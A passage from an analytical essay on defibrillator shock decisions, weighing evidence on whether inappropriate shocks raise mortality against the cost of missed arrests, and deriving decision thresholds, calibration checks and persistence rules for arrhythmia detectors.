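Poole and colleagues did not establish what caused the deaths. They suggested that atrial fibrillation might explain them, or that shocks might weaken a vulnerable heart, especially when a patient receives several. The Heart Rhythm Society objected publicly when the results appeared. DAIC's *Study Finds Defibrillator Shocks May Increase Mortality, HRS Disputes Claim* (2008) quotes the society's president, Mark Estes, stressing that SCD-HeFT showed the devices save lives. This is true, but it doesn't settle whether shocks cause harm, because a device can save lives overall and still harm some patients with its mistakes.

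### Does the illness kill, or the shock?

People with heart failure who develop atrial fibrillation, a leading cause of wrong shocks, die more often whether or not they have a defibrillator. A comment in the American College of Cardiology's *Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shocks* (2011) applies this to the Leiden figures. According to the comment, a shock can injure the heart, but one shock is unlikely to do enough damage to raise the risk of death by 60%, so the shock is a marker of illness.

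Adjustment can remove only part of this problem. Van Rees and colleagues adjusted for a history of atrial fibrillation, but this does not account for patients who first develop it during the study or whose heart failure worsens later. Both groups are more likely to receive a wrong shock and more likely to die.

Powell, Saxon and colleagues (2013) tried to separate the two explanations by grouping patients by what had triggered the shock. Their ALTITUDE study, *Survival after shock therapy in implantable cardioverter-defibrillator and cardiac resynchronization therapy-defibrillator recipients*, used Boston Scientific's remote monitoring network. Seven electrophysiologists reviewed the first shocks of 3,809 patients, and the team compared these patients with 3,630 others who had no shock, matched by age, sex, year of implant and device type.

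| What triggered the first shock | Hazard ratio for death, compared with no shock | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| VF, or VT with a changing waveform | 2.10 | p < 0.0001 |
| VT with a constant waveform | 1.65 | p < 0.0001 |
| Atrial fibrillation or flutter | 1.61 | 1.17 to 2.21 |
| Normal fast heartbeat or other SVT | 0.97 | 0.68 to 1.37 |
| Noise, artefact or oversensing | 0.91 | 0.50 to 1.67 |

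The last row is the most useful because these patients received a shock without having an arrhythmia. If the current itself doubled the death rate, they should have died more often too, but they didn't. Among the wrong shocks, only those for atrial fibrillation or flutter were associated with extra deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *ALTITUDE Study Finds Risk of Mortality from ICDs Related to Underlying Arrhythmia* (2013) describes an editorial that accepted this interpretation, co-written by Jeanne Poole, who had led the SCD-HeFT analysis.

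This evidence doesn't settle the question. The noise group had only about 170 patients, and its interval includes a 67% increase in deaths. The study also didn't match patients by how ill they were. Someone whose heart rate reaches the shock range during exercise may be fitter than the average recipient, which could hide a small harm. Most importantly, the study included only patients who survived the first shock, so it excludes deaths caused immediately by that shock.

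The atrial fibrillation result doesn't rule out harm from the shock itself either. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* argues that wrong shocks themselves raise mortality, and lists blood clots, weakened heart muscle and new arrhythmias among the possible reasons. Clots can form in the upper chambers during atrial fibrillation, and a shock that restores the normal rhythm can release one. To test whether the shock itself raises mortality, researchers would have to compare people shocked during atrial fibrillation with people who had equally severe atrial fibrillation and no shock.

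Later cohorts mostly support the ALTITUDE result. Fleeman and Aleong describe a study of 1,411 patients in which repeated shocks for atrial fibrillation were associated with a higher death rate (hazard ratio 1.4), but shocks caused by a failed lead were not. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* reports that a single shock for atrial fibrillation made no difference in that study. In MADIT-CRT, a trial of devices that also coordinate the two ventricles, patients with justified shocks had 2.3 times the death rate, and patients with wrong shocks had no significant increase (P = 0.42).

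The largest recent analysis of trial data is Aktas and colleagues' *Survival After Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shock* (2021), which combined 5,516 patients from five trials, including MADIT II, the source of the 2.29 figure. The review of tachycardia therapies mentioned earlier reports that only a first justified shock raised the risk of death in the combined data. The risk rose most, to more than 2.8 times, after shocks for VF and for VT of at least 200 beats per minute. A second justified shock added no further risk, which again suggests that the disease matters more than the amount of current. The American College of Cardiology's *Survival After ICD Shocks* (2021) also reports lower mortality after wrong shocks than after justified treatment of fast VT or VF, although this comparison alone doesn't show that wrong shocks are harmless.

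*Real-World Efficacy and Safety of the Subcutaneous Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator* (2025) describes a small registry in which none of the eight patients who received wrong shocks died during 35 months of follow-up. Eight patients are too few to rule out even a large increase in the risk of death.

### Evidence from randomised trials

A trial can't ethically give people wrong shocks at random. The SIMPLE trial came fairly close by assigning 2,500 people receiving a defibrillator either to a test, in which doctors start VF and let the device end it with a shock, or to no test. Mortality was the same in both groups, but the tested group had slightly more complications (4.5% against 3.2%, P = 0.08) and a few more patients who needed emergency intubation (0.6% against 0.1%).

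Random assignment removes the problem of sicker patients receiving more shocks, so this is good evidence that a single shock rarely causes a later death. But the shock was planned and a medical team was in the room, so the result is much weaker evidence about repeated shocks at home.

Trials of device settings seem to support the opposite conclusion. Tan and colleagues combined six studies, most of them randomised, in which some patients' devices were set to act more slowly. These settings halved wrong shocks over a year, and deaths fell by 30% (16 to 41%). In MADIT-RIT alone, the hazard ratio for death was 0.45.

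These results show that the cautious settings were safer, but a simple calculation suggests that fewer wrong shocks can't be the main reason. If the settings cut the share of patients with a wrong shock from 6% to 3%, and a wrong shock doubled the death rate, total deaths would fall by about 3%. Even if a wrong shock multiplied the death rate by five, total deaths would fall by only about 10%.

The rest of the drop must have another cause, such as chance or fewer unnecessary bursts of pacing. In a separate analysis by Scott and colleagues, longer waits reduced wrong bursts of pacing by 65% and justified ones by 75%. Both reductions are larger than the halving of wrong shocks, and pacing can speed up a rhythm that would have stopped without treatment.

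### Deaths soon after a wrong shock

Just ten SCD-HeFT patients died after receiving only wrong shocks. Two of them died suddenly from an arrhythmia and four from heart failure. The earliest death came on the day of the shock, and half came within 294 days.

When Poole and colleagues excluded shocks in the last 24 hours of life, the hazard ratio for wrong shocks fell from 1.98 to 1.57, with a confidence interval (0.99 to 2.50) that just included no effect. So some deaths followed soon after a wrong shock. The timing doesn't show whether the shocks caused the deaths, because a failing heart can produce the fast rhythms that a detector misclassifies. Some fatal shocks may also be missing from the data, since the researchers could read the device after death in only 64 of 173 cases.

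In a review of 317 deaths among people with implants, 28% were sudden. In 29% of the sudden deaths, or about 26 people, the heart still had electrical activity after a shock but produced no pulse. A heart may therefore fail to recover after a shock. But many of these shocks were probably justified, and if someone was already in cardiac arrest, the arrest is more likely than the shock to be why the heart didn't recover.

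### What a missed arrest costs

The harm of a missed event depends on the rhythm and on who is nearby. For VF, the estimate also depends on whether the Avive summary's 7 to 10% fall in survival per minute means percentage points or a share of the remaining chance. The table shows both, assuming a 100% chance of survival at the moment of collapse.

| Delay before the shock | Survival, if the fall is in percentage points | Survival, if the fall is a share of what remains |
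|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 90 to 93% | 90 to 93% |
| 3 minutes | 70 to 79% | 73 to 80% |
| 5 minutes | 50 to 65% | 59 to 70% |
| 10 minutes | 0 to 30% | 35 to 48% |

It is optimistic to assume that survival starts at 100%. In SCD-HeFT, at least 20 of the 182 patients who had a justified shock died within a day of the first one, although their implants had responded quickly. Chest compressions slow the decline in survival, so the table is most relevant when nobody gives them. The table also leaves out brain damage in survivors.

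A public defibrillator that misses ventricular fibrillation usually has another chance to detect it, because it analyses the rhythm again after about two minutes of chest compressions. If survival falls by 7 to 10 percentage points a minute, the delay would lower it by 14 to 20 points, or less if the compressions are good. A person who lives alone and wears a defibrillator in bed may have no one to help if the device misses the arrest.

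Missing a VT is less dangerous on average, because some episodes stop without treatment and some people stay awake long enough to get help. SCD-HeFT allows a rough estimate of the harm of a miss across the mix of rhythms that an implant treats. In that trial, 182 of the 829 people assigned to an implant died, and the implant reduced the risk of death by 23%. A group of the same size without implants would therefore have had about 236 deaths, or 54 more. The number of patients who had justified shocks was also 182, by coincidence, so the devices prevented about three deaths for every ten patients they treated.

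This understates the danger of missing VF, because the ten include people with VT. It also subtracts from the benefit any deaths that the implants caused. The people saved were seriously ill, but of the patients who survived the first day after a justified shock, about 86% were alive a year later.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The table below puts the two harms side by side. Some entries need explaining:

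- **Death after a wrong shock.** The low estimate follows ALTITUDE, which found no extra deaths after shocks for noise or a normal fast heartbeat. The middle one starts from PRAETORIAN, where at most three arrhythmias set off by wrong shocks failed to end on their own, among 70 patients with wrong shocks. If the device failed to stop one in ten of these, about 4 patients in 1,000 would die. The one in ten is a guess. The high estimate treats the SCD-HeFT association as entirely causal. In that trial, 5.1% of patients with only wrong shocks died within a year of the first one, and a hazard ratio of 1.98 would make the shock responsible for about half of those deaths.
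- **Cost.** The low figure assumes that half of the care would have been necessary anyway. The high one is the average cost after a justified shock.
- **Death after a missed event.** The low estimate comes from the SCD-HeFT calculation. The middle one assumes VF and an eight-minute wait for another defibrillator. The high one assumes VF in someone who is alone.

| Harm | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
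| Wrong shock: pain and distress | Brief pain (data) | Lower quality of life for a month (partly judgement) | Lasting anxiety or depression (judgement) |
| Wrong shock: starts a ventricular arrhythmia, per shock | 1.5% (data) | 3% (data) | 6% (data) |
| Wrong shock: healthcare cost, per shock | $2,200 (judgement) | $4,470 (data) | $5,600 (judgement) |
| Wrong shock: patient gives up the device | 0% (judgement) | 1% (judgement) | 5% (judgement) |
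| Wrong shock: deaths within a year, per 1,000 patients | 0 (data) | 4 (mostly judgement) | 25 (data, if the link is causal) |
| Missed event: deaths per 1,000 events | 300 (data, by rough calculation) | 700 (data and judgement) | Nearly 1,000 (judgement) |
| Late shock in VF: survival lost per minute | 7 points (data) | 8.5 points (midpoint) | 10 points (data) |

Giving up the device after a wrong shock could matter nearly as much as the shock's direct risk of death. A patient with a rate of three true events per 100 person-years who goes five years without protection has a 15% chance of an event and, at the low estimate, a 4.5% chance of dying from it. If 5% of patients gave up the device after a wrong shock, about 2 in 1,000 of those shocked would die as a result.

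If we count only direct deaths, one missed event is as harmful as wrong shocks to about 175 patients under the middle estimates. The figure drops to 12 if we use the high estimate of harm from a shock and the low estimate of harm from a missed event. Including pain, fear and cost lowers it further, by an amount that depends on how much weight patients give them.

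## Setting the threshold for acting

A detector can at best estimate the probability that a cardiac arrest is under way, so its designers must decide how high that probability has to be before the device gives a shock. This threshold depends on how much good a justified shock does and how much harm a wrong one does. The same reasoning applies to hand-written rules, but it suits learned classifiers especially well because many already output something like a probability.

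### The rule

Let B be the benefit of a justified shock and H the harm of a wrong one, both in the same unit. B is the difference a shock makes to someone who is in cardiac arrest, and H is the difference it makes to someone who isn't. If the probability of an arrest is p, a shock brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The device should act when the benefit is larger:

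p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H / (H + B)

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced this rule for medical treatment in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) retrace the derivation in *The threshold model revisited* and write the threshold in the equivalent form 1/(1 + B/H). Elkan (2001) derived it for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. He notes that it can be right to act as if something were true when it is probably false. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose far more from a fraud than from annoying a customer.

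Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A widely used dataset on bank loans assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer, for the lost profit, and 0 to refusing a bad one. But the bank's cash flow is the same after either refusal, so the two costs should be equal. The equivalent mistake with a defibrillator is to count a missed arrest as one death and a justified shock as no loss, since some people die even after a correct shock. If a shock raises the chance of survival from 20% to 70%, B is 0.5, not 1. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) extends the rule to treatments that sometimes fail. The less often the shock works, the higher the threshold should be.

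### A worked case

Suppose B is 0.5 and H is 0.02, so a wrong shock is as bad as a 2% chance of death. The middle estimate of direct deaths from wrong shocks was 4 in 1,000, so most of H represents pain, fear, cost and the risk that the patient gives up the device. The threshold is 0.02/0.52, or 3.8%, so the device should act even when the odds are 25 to 1 against an arrest.

Even a low threshold requires strong evidence, because the device starts from a very low probability of cardiac arrest. If wearers have one arrest per 100 patient-months, and each month contains 518,400 five-second windows, the chance that an arrest begins in a given window is about 2 in 100 million. The evidence must multiply the odds by about 2 million to reach the threshold.

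A detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity is 99 times as likely to give a "shock" verdict during an arrest as at other times (0.99/0.01). If errors in successive windows are independent, each "shock" verdict multiplies the odds of an arrest by 99.

| "Shock" verdicts in a row | Odds multiplied by | Probability of an arrest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.000002% |
| 1 | 99 | 0.0002% |
| 2 | 9,801 | 0.02% |
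| 3 | 970,299 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 96 million | 65% |
| 5 | 9.5 billion | 99.5% |

Three verdicts fall just short of 3.8%, so the device needs four, which take 20 seconds.

A detector can therefore need very high specificity even when the threshold for acting is low. The threshold applies to the probability after the evidence is taken into account, and high specificity makes the evidence strong enough to raise the probability that far. To reach even 3.8% on a single window, a detector would need a specificity of about 99.99995%.

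A public defibrillator starts from a much higher probability of a shockable rhythm because a bystander has already found someone unresponsive. Say the probability is 25% among the people it is used on. One "shock" result from the same detector raises it to 97%, and one "no shock" result lowers it to 0.3%, so a single window is enough to decide either way.

In this example, H also depends on how often the device gives wrong shocks. A device that always acted at exactly 3.8% would give 25 wrong shocks for every right one, or one wrong shock every four months for these wearers. Few people would keep wearing it, and the harm of each wrong shock would then be much larger than 0.02. Designers should check that their value of H still makes sense at the rate of wrong shocks it leads to. With four independent windows, 0.02 still makes sense because the device would give about one wrong shock for every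 two right ones.

Assuming independence is optimistic, however, because false verdicts often occur in consecutive windows. With five independent windows, the calculation predicts one wrong shock in about 19,000 patient-months. The rule-based implants in ISIS-ICD delivered one in about 410 patient-months.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule works only if the probabilities are right. A model is well calibrated if about 4% of the windows it rates at 4% contain an arrest. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) note in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, while boosted trees, a relative of random forests, tend to be underconfident.

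If miscalibration leads to the wrong decision, the expected loss is (B + H) times the distance between the true probability and the threshold. For example, if the model outputs 10% when the true probability is 1%, the device wrongly gives a shock, and the loss is 0.52 × (0.038 − 0.01), equivalent to about 15 deaths per 1,000 such decisions. If the model outputs 1% when the true probability is 10%, the device wrongly withholds the shock, and the loss is about 32 per 1,000. Miscalibration does no harm when the output and the true probability are on the same side of the threshold.

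Developers can correct for miscalibration in two ways. They can recalibrate the model, replacing each output with the frequency of arrests observed at that output, or they can leave the outputs alone and move the threshold to the output at which 3.8% of windows contain an arrest. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that both methods remove the loss from miscalibration, as long as the observed frequency never falls when the output rises. Both methods need the same data.

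For a wearable device, a bigger distortion comes from the training set. As Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, developers often train medical models on a more even mix of classes than the models will meet in use. Elkan's paper contains a correction, which is simplest in odds:

true odds = model's odds × (odds of an arrest in use / odds of an arrest in the training set)

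Suppose half the training windows showed an arrest and the model outputs 99.9% for a new window. After the correction, the probability of an arrest is about 1 in 52,000. The output for one window would have to exceed 99.99995% to reach the threshold, and a test on a few thousand recordings can't show whether a model is accurate at that level.

The correction also assumes that both arrests and harmless signals look the same in training and in use. This is doubtful for harmless signals. A training set of hospital recordings may include many examples of atrial fibrillation but none of people brushing their teeth, and adjusting for how common arrests are can't make up for the missing signals.

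To check calibration, developers group predictions by output and compare each group's average with the share that turned out to be arrests. A group of 500 cases rated at 4% should include about 20 arrests, but even then the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 2.5 to 6%. Collecting 20 arrests from these wearers would take about 2,000 patient-months, and most of those arrests would pass through the 4% range too quickly to help. A more practical method is to measure how often each score occurs in stored recordings of arrests and, separately, in long recordings of ordinary wear. Dividing the first frequency by the second gives the factor by which that score should multiply the odds of an arrest.

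Flores and colleagues show that a device can decide correctly at a given threshold without being calibrated everywhere, as long as cases scored above the threshold have true probabilities above it and cases scored below have true probabilities below it. If the harms or the frequency of arrests are uncertain, the model must be calibrated across the whole range of plausible thresholds. Common performance measures don't test this. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases, describes how the model would perform if it were already perfectly calibrated. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a model that gave every window a probability of 2 in 100 million would be perfectly calibrated but would never save anyone.

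Calibration can also hide differences between groups. Suppose that half of the windows rated at 10% come from people out running, whose true probability is 1%, and half from people lying in bed, whose true probability is 19%. The average is 10%, so the scores pass the calibration check, but the device shocks the runners when it shouldn't. Moving the threshold can't help because both groups have the same score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this grouping loss. To reduce it, the device needs an input that distinguishes the groups, such as data from a motion sensor.

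### Waiting as a third choice

Under the rule so far, the device can only shock or not shock. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, gave doctors a third choice. A doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treats if it is above an upper one, and orders a test if it is in between.

Chow (1957) had already worked out something similar for machines that read printed characters, assigning separate weights to errors, correct answers and rejections, in which the machine declines to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version of Chow's later rule. If an error has a weight of 1 and a rejection has a weight of 0.2, the machine answers "yes" when the probability that "yes" is correct is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and declines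 to answer in between.

When the two errors have different costs, the thresholds are not symmetrical. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives them for a system that can refer a case to a reviewer who never makes mistakes. With our values of B and H and a review cost of 0.005, the device would refer every case with an estimated probability between 1% and 75%. If a review cost more than about 0.019, the device should never refer a case. These thresholds depend on calibration. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors.

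A defibrillator cannot refer an uncertain case to a reviewer, so when its classifier declines to decide, it reads the next window. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, described a procedure for deciding when to stop collecting data. The user chooses how much risk of each error to accept, then collects observations until the total evidence is strong enough for one answer. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, among all tests with the same error rates, this one needs the fewest observations on average. Their proof applies to a choice between two fully specified hypotheses. A defibrillator faces a harder problem because an arrest can start at any moment, so it must keep checking even after it decides not to shock.

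Adding up the evidence still improves on requiring four "shock" verdicts in a row. If the detector misreads the fourth window of a real cardiac arrest, a device that requires an unbroken run has to start again and acts after eight windows, or 40 seconds. A device that adds up the evidence subtracts one from its count of three, needs two more "shock" verdicts, and acts after six windows, or 30 seconds.

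Wald's test assigns the same penalty to every observation, but during a cardiac arrest, waiting for each one lowers the patient's chance of survival. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, review methods that add a penalty for delay to the penalty for error and look for the moment when the total is lowest. They note that the penalty for delay may depend on the true class. With a defibrillator it does, because waiting harms only people in arrest. They also found that very simple methods often did surprisingly well, including one that decides as soon as the model's confidence passes a fixed level. However, much of the earlier evidence in this field is flawed because, in 71% of the standard datasets, each recording had been rescaled using its whole length, including the part that a device deciding early would not yet have seen.

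### What a delay is worth

Economists encountered the same problem when studying land development. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, showed that building on wild land has a hidden disadvantage if it cannot be undone, because the owner loses the chance to decide later with better information. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines the value of that chance as the expected result if the owner learns the facts before choosing, minus the best expected result if the owner must choose on present knowledge. This value is never negative, but it is zero if the owner would learn nothing by waiting.

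The forest in these models doesn't deteriorate while the owner waits. The OECD's comparison with climate policy in *Quasi-option value* is closer, because spending on control is hard to recover but warming continues during the delay. The same problem arises with a defibrillator, since both shocking and waiting can do harm.

A ten-second wait gives the device two more windows, and it then gives a shock unless both indicate no arrest. If survival falls evenly by 8.5 percentage points a minute, the wait lowers survival by 1.4 points when the arrest is real. The table shows the net benefit in lives per 1,000 such moments, with the harm of wrong shocks converted at H = 0.02.

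| Situation | Shock now | Wait ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of an arrest, reliable new windows | 32 | 48 |
| 99.5% chance of an arrest, reliable new windows | 497 | 483 |
| 10% chance of an arrest, new windows just repeat the old verdict | 32 | 31 |

Waiting is better in the first row because the new information saves about 18 lives per 1,000 and the delay loses only 1.4. In the second row, waiting adds almost no information, so it loses 14 lives. The third row has the same probability as the first, but waiting does not help because the signal that misled the detector, perhaps a fast atrial fibrillation, is still there.

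The option to wait also raises the earlier answer from four windows to five. After four, the probability is 65%. Waiting five more seconds loses 4.6 lives per 1,000 but prevents wrong shocks equivalent to 6.9, so the device should read a fifth window but not a sixth. The simple threshold shows when a shock is better than never giving one, but a device that can wait should act only when a shock now is also better than one slightly later.

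A learned model can also make the whole decision. *Primal–Dual Alternating Neural Learning for Timely Classification with Performance Guarantees* (2026) trains a network that at each step stops with a "yes", stops with a "no" or continues. The paper treats sensitivity, specificity and the penalty for waiting as competing goals. No single rule is best on all three, so someone still has to choose which trade-off to accept.

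### Objections to the calculation

Some philosophers deny that we may add up harms to different people. On this view, no number of painful shocks to others can outweigh one person's death, because nobody experiences the total. The objection is weaker here than in many other cases because each wearer faces both risks. Someone who accepts a small chance of a wrong shock for a better chance of surviving a cardiac arrest is trading one risk to themselves for another, much as a patient does before an operation.

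That reply doesn't cover a person who collapses in an airport and hasn't agreed to anything. Among wearers, a single threshold gives more of the wrong shocks to people with atrial fibrillation. Setting different thresholds for different patients would reduce this disparity and may not require a new model. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) notes that one trained model can serve many ways of weighing errors if users adjust the decision instead of the training.

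If pain can't count against lives at all, H includes only deaths and falls from 0.02 to 0.004. The threshold then drops to 0.8%, so the device should act more readily, which supporters of the objection may not expect.

Another objection is that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and the device itself causes a wrong shock, while a death after a missed arrest is caused by the disease. Designers can account for this by giving extra weight to harm the device causes. Djulbegovic and colleagues include such a weight in their model for patients who value harms and benefits differently. If harm counts five times as much, H becomes 0.1 and the threshold rises to 17%.

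How much more weight to give harm the device causes than harm it fails to prevent depends partly on what the device is for. The patient accepted the defibrillator, and its makers sold it, to stop cardiac arrests. A miss therefore seems more like a broken promise than like a stranger's failure to rescue someone, which merely allows a death. An absolute ban on causing harm isn't plausible here, because it would rule out every defibrillator and most surgery.

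The most practical objection is that nobody knows H. There is no natural way to weigh pain and fear against death, and even the estimates of direct deaths ranged from 0 to 25 per 1,000 patients. But the decision depends only on the ratio of B to H, and *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* points out that an analyst can work with the threshold directly, without estimating B and H separately. A doctor could ask patients how many wrong shocks they would accept for one justified shock. An answer of 25 gives a threshold of 1/26, or 3.8%, and an answer of 5 gives 1/6, or 17%.

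The table shows how much the design changes with H when B is fixed at 0.5 and the windows are independent. The last column includes the loss from delay and the value of waiting.

| H | Threshold | "Shock" verdicts needed to reach it | Best number of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.8% | 3 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 3.8% | 4 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 67% | 5 | 5 |

Any H from about 0.014 to 1.3 leads to the same five windows, so people who disagree strongly about H could still agree on the device. At the top of that range, a wrong shock would be worse than certain death. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it would have to weight caused harm about 65 times as heavily as allowed harm to want a sixth window.

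This agreement depends on strong evidence from each window. If errors tend to repeat, each further "shock" verdict might multiply the odds by only 3. The device would then need 14 windows, or 70 seconds, to reach the threshold at H = 0.02, and 16 windows at H = 0.2. The weaker evidence would delay the shock to a person in arrest by 50 seconds, and using the tenfold higher estimate of harm would add another ten.

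## Automatic checks between the verdict and the action

A designer can add several checks between a "shock" verdict and the shock without changing the classifier. Each check prevents some wrong shocks but delays or blocks some that patients need. Nearly all the clinical evidence on this trade-off comes from implants that use hand-written rules.

### A minimum heart rate

The simplest check blocks a shock when the heart rate is below a set limit. Raising the limit from 170 to 200 beats per minute excludes most fast heartbeats during exercise and much atrial fibrillation, without adding delay. It helps less when the device counts heartbeats twice, and it leaves ventricular tachycardia slower than the limit untreated.

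*The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 primary-prevention patients whose implanted defibrillators treated only heart rates above 220 beats per minute. About 2% a year received inappropriate therapy and 3.5% appropriate therapy. Only 1.9% had symptoms from ventricular arrhythmias between 170 and 220, which the devices did not treat, and the investigators attributed no deaths to the setting. The registry had no control group, so its results can't rule out that a lower limit would have saved lives.

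A device can also use two limits. Early subcutaneous defibrillators gave a shock for any heart rate above 180 beats per minute. *Safety, Efficacy and Evidence Base for Use of the Subcutaneous Implantable Cardioverter* (Adduci, Palano and Francia, 2018) describes the later arrangement, in which the device checks the shape of the beats when the rate is between 170 and 220 and uses rate alone above 220. This significantly reduced wrong shocks, and the shape check can't block treatment of the fastest rhythms.

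### Requiring several verdicts to agree

A persistence rule makes the device wait until the evidence repeats. Implants usually apply it to the intervals between heartbeats. Under an "18 of 24" rule, at least 18 of the last 24 intervals must be shorter than the limit.

Waiting filters out scattered errors and spares patients shocks for arrhythmias that stop by themselves. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports an earlier study by Maurizio Gasparini and colleagues in which 91% of fast VT episodes and 66% of VF episodes ended within 30 beats. Many of the VF episodes were presumably short bursts that merely reached the device's rate limit for VF. Patients don't need shocks for such episodes, although the shocks aren't inappropriate in the usual sense, since the rhythm is ventricular.

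For a classifier that reads windows, suppose that k of n verdicts must agree. Let q be the chance that a harmless window gets a "shock" verdict, let Se be the sensitivity per window, and let C(n, j) be the number of ways to choose j windows from n. If errors are independent:

chance of a false trigger = sum over j from k to n of C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j)

chance of a miss = sum over j from 0 to k − 1 of C(n, j) × Se^j × (1 − Se)^(n − j)

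If a classifier has 99% sensitivity and specificity, a rule that acts only when at least 4 of 5 windows are positive has about a 5 in 100 million chance of triggering falsely on any given five windows, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a real event.

A wearable device checks the rule again after every window. When errors are rare, the number of false triggers in a month of harmless rhythm is about 518,400 × C(n − 1, k − 1) × q^k, because each false trigger requires one false verdict followed by k − 1 more in the next n − 1 windows.

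| Rule | Shortest delay | False triggers per month | Arrests missed in the first n windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5 seconds | 5,184 | 1% |
| 3 of 3 | 15 seconds | 0.5 | 3.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 15 seconds | 3 | 0.001% |
| 4 of 4 | 20 seconds | 0.005 | 3.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 25 seconds | 0.00005 | 4.9% |

Relaxing the rule from "4 of 4" to "4 of 5" makes false triggers four times as common but cuts misses by a factor of 40. Most of these misses are delays, because the device keeps checking. Under "4 of 5", a single misread window delays the trigger by only five seconds.

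### A persistence rule on a neural network

Siegel, Juutinen and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Pattern Recognition in Cardiological Conditions*, built a persistence rule into a learned detector for public defibrillators. Their neural network classifies three-second ECG segments, which they first convert into images of the signal's frequencies. The detector decides on blocks of three consecutive segments, so a decision can take up to nine seconds. At a loss of 8.5 percentage points a minute, a nine-second delay lowers survival by about 1.3 points.

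The team trained the network on recordings from four public databases, each time leaving out one person and testing on that person. The test covered 19,802 blocks, of which 2,495 were shockable. The network missed about 9 shockable blocks and wrongly classified about 54 others as shockable, for a sensitivity of 99.63% and a specificity of 99.69%.

Cardiologists then reviewed the misclassified blocks and disagreed with the database's label for 73% of them. With the new labels, the preprint reports a sensitivity of 99.76%, a specificity of 99.87% and an accuracy of 99.92%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because accuracy is a weighted average of the other two and can't be higher than both. Also, if the cardiologists examined only the blocks on which the network and the label disagreed, they could find labels that had wrongly counted against the network, but not labels that had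 wrongly counted in its favour. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and the original figures seem safer to use.

A public defibrillator could probably work well with these automatic checks. A wearable one would need more, because a month contains 288,000 nine-second blocks, and at a specificity of 99.69%, roughly 890 of them would be false positives.

### When errors share a cause

The formulas fail when one cause spoils many windows in a row. Suppose an electrode comes loose for five minutes once every ten months, and the classifier outputs "shock" for 90% of the 60 windows in that time. This adds about five false windows a month to the 5,184 it already produces, so its measured specificity hardly changes.

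But the loose electrode will almost certainly satisfy a "4 of 5" rule, so it adds 0.1 wrong shocks a month to the 0.02 that the formula predicts. A "5 of 5" rule lowers the predicted number to 0.00005, but the device still gives about 0.1 wrong shocks a month because 60 bad windows will almost certainly contain five "shock" verdicts in a row. To prevent these shocks, a persistence rule would have to cover a longer period than the electrode stays loose.

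Misses can share a cause too. A detector with 99% sensitivity might misread one window in every hundred, scattered over all arrests, or it might misread every window of one arrest in a hundred, perhaps because that person's VF produces a weak signal. In the second case, the "4 of 5" rule misses 1% of arrests instead of 0.1%, and checking more windows doesn't help.

### A second signal

If an error lasts too long to wait out, the device can check another signal that the same cause doesn't affect. For example, a loose electrode changes the electrical contact with the skin, which the device can measure separately from the heart rhythm.

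Implanted defibrillators with a second lead in the heart's upper chambers are the best-studied case. Fleeman and Aleong report that several pooled analyses found no reduction in wrong shocks with the second lead, even though it shows directly whether a fast rhythm started above the ventricles. In a large review of primary-prevention patients who didn't need pacing, those with the second lead had no fewer wrong shocks, hospital stays or deaths. One possible reason is that the rules for a single lead already catch many of the same errors.

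Checks aimed at a known error have done better. Fleeman and Aleong describe PainFree SST, a study of implants that combined cautious settings with software against T-wave oversensing (double counting) and lead noise. The software avoided inappropriate therapy in 98% of T-wave oversensing episodes, and the rate of wrong shocks was 1.9% a year.

### Rechecking, pacing first and limiting repeats

A defibrillator has to charge its capacitor before it can give a shock. Charging took about eight seconds in one recording in *Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017). The device can keep reading the rhythm while it charges and cancel the shock if the heart recovers. This check doesn't delay a needed shock, but it can cancel one if the device wrongly detects a recovery.

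Many transvenous implants also try a milder action first, a burst of rapid pacing. *Shocks Ventricular Arrhythmias In Patients With ICD* describes PREPARE, a study of 700 patients whose devices paced once before shocking heart rates between 182 and 250 beats per minute. In the first year, 9% received a shock, compared with 17% of a control group drawn from two earlier trials. However, *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions* explains that PREPARE also lengthened detection, so the difference can't be attributed to pacing alone.

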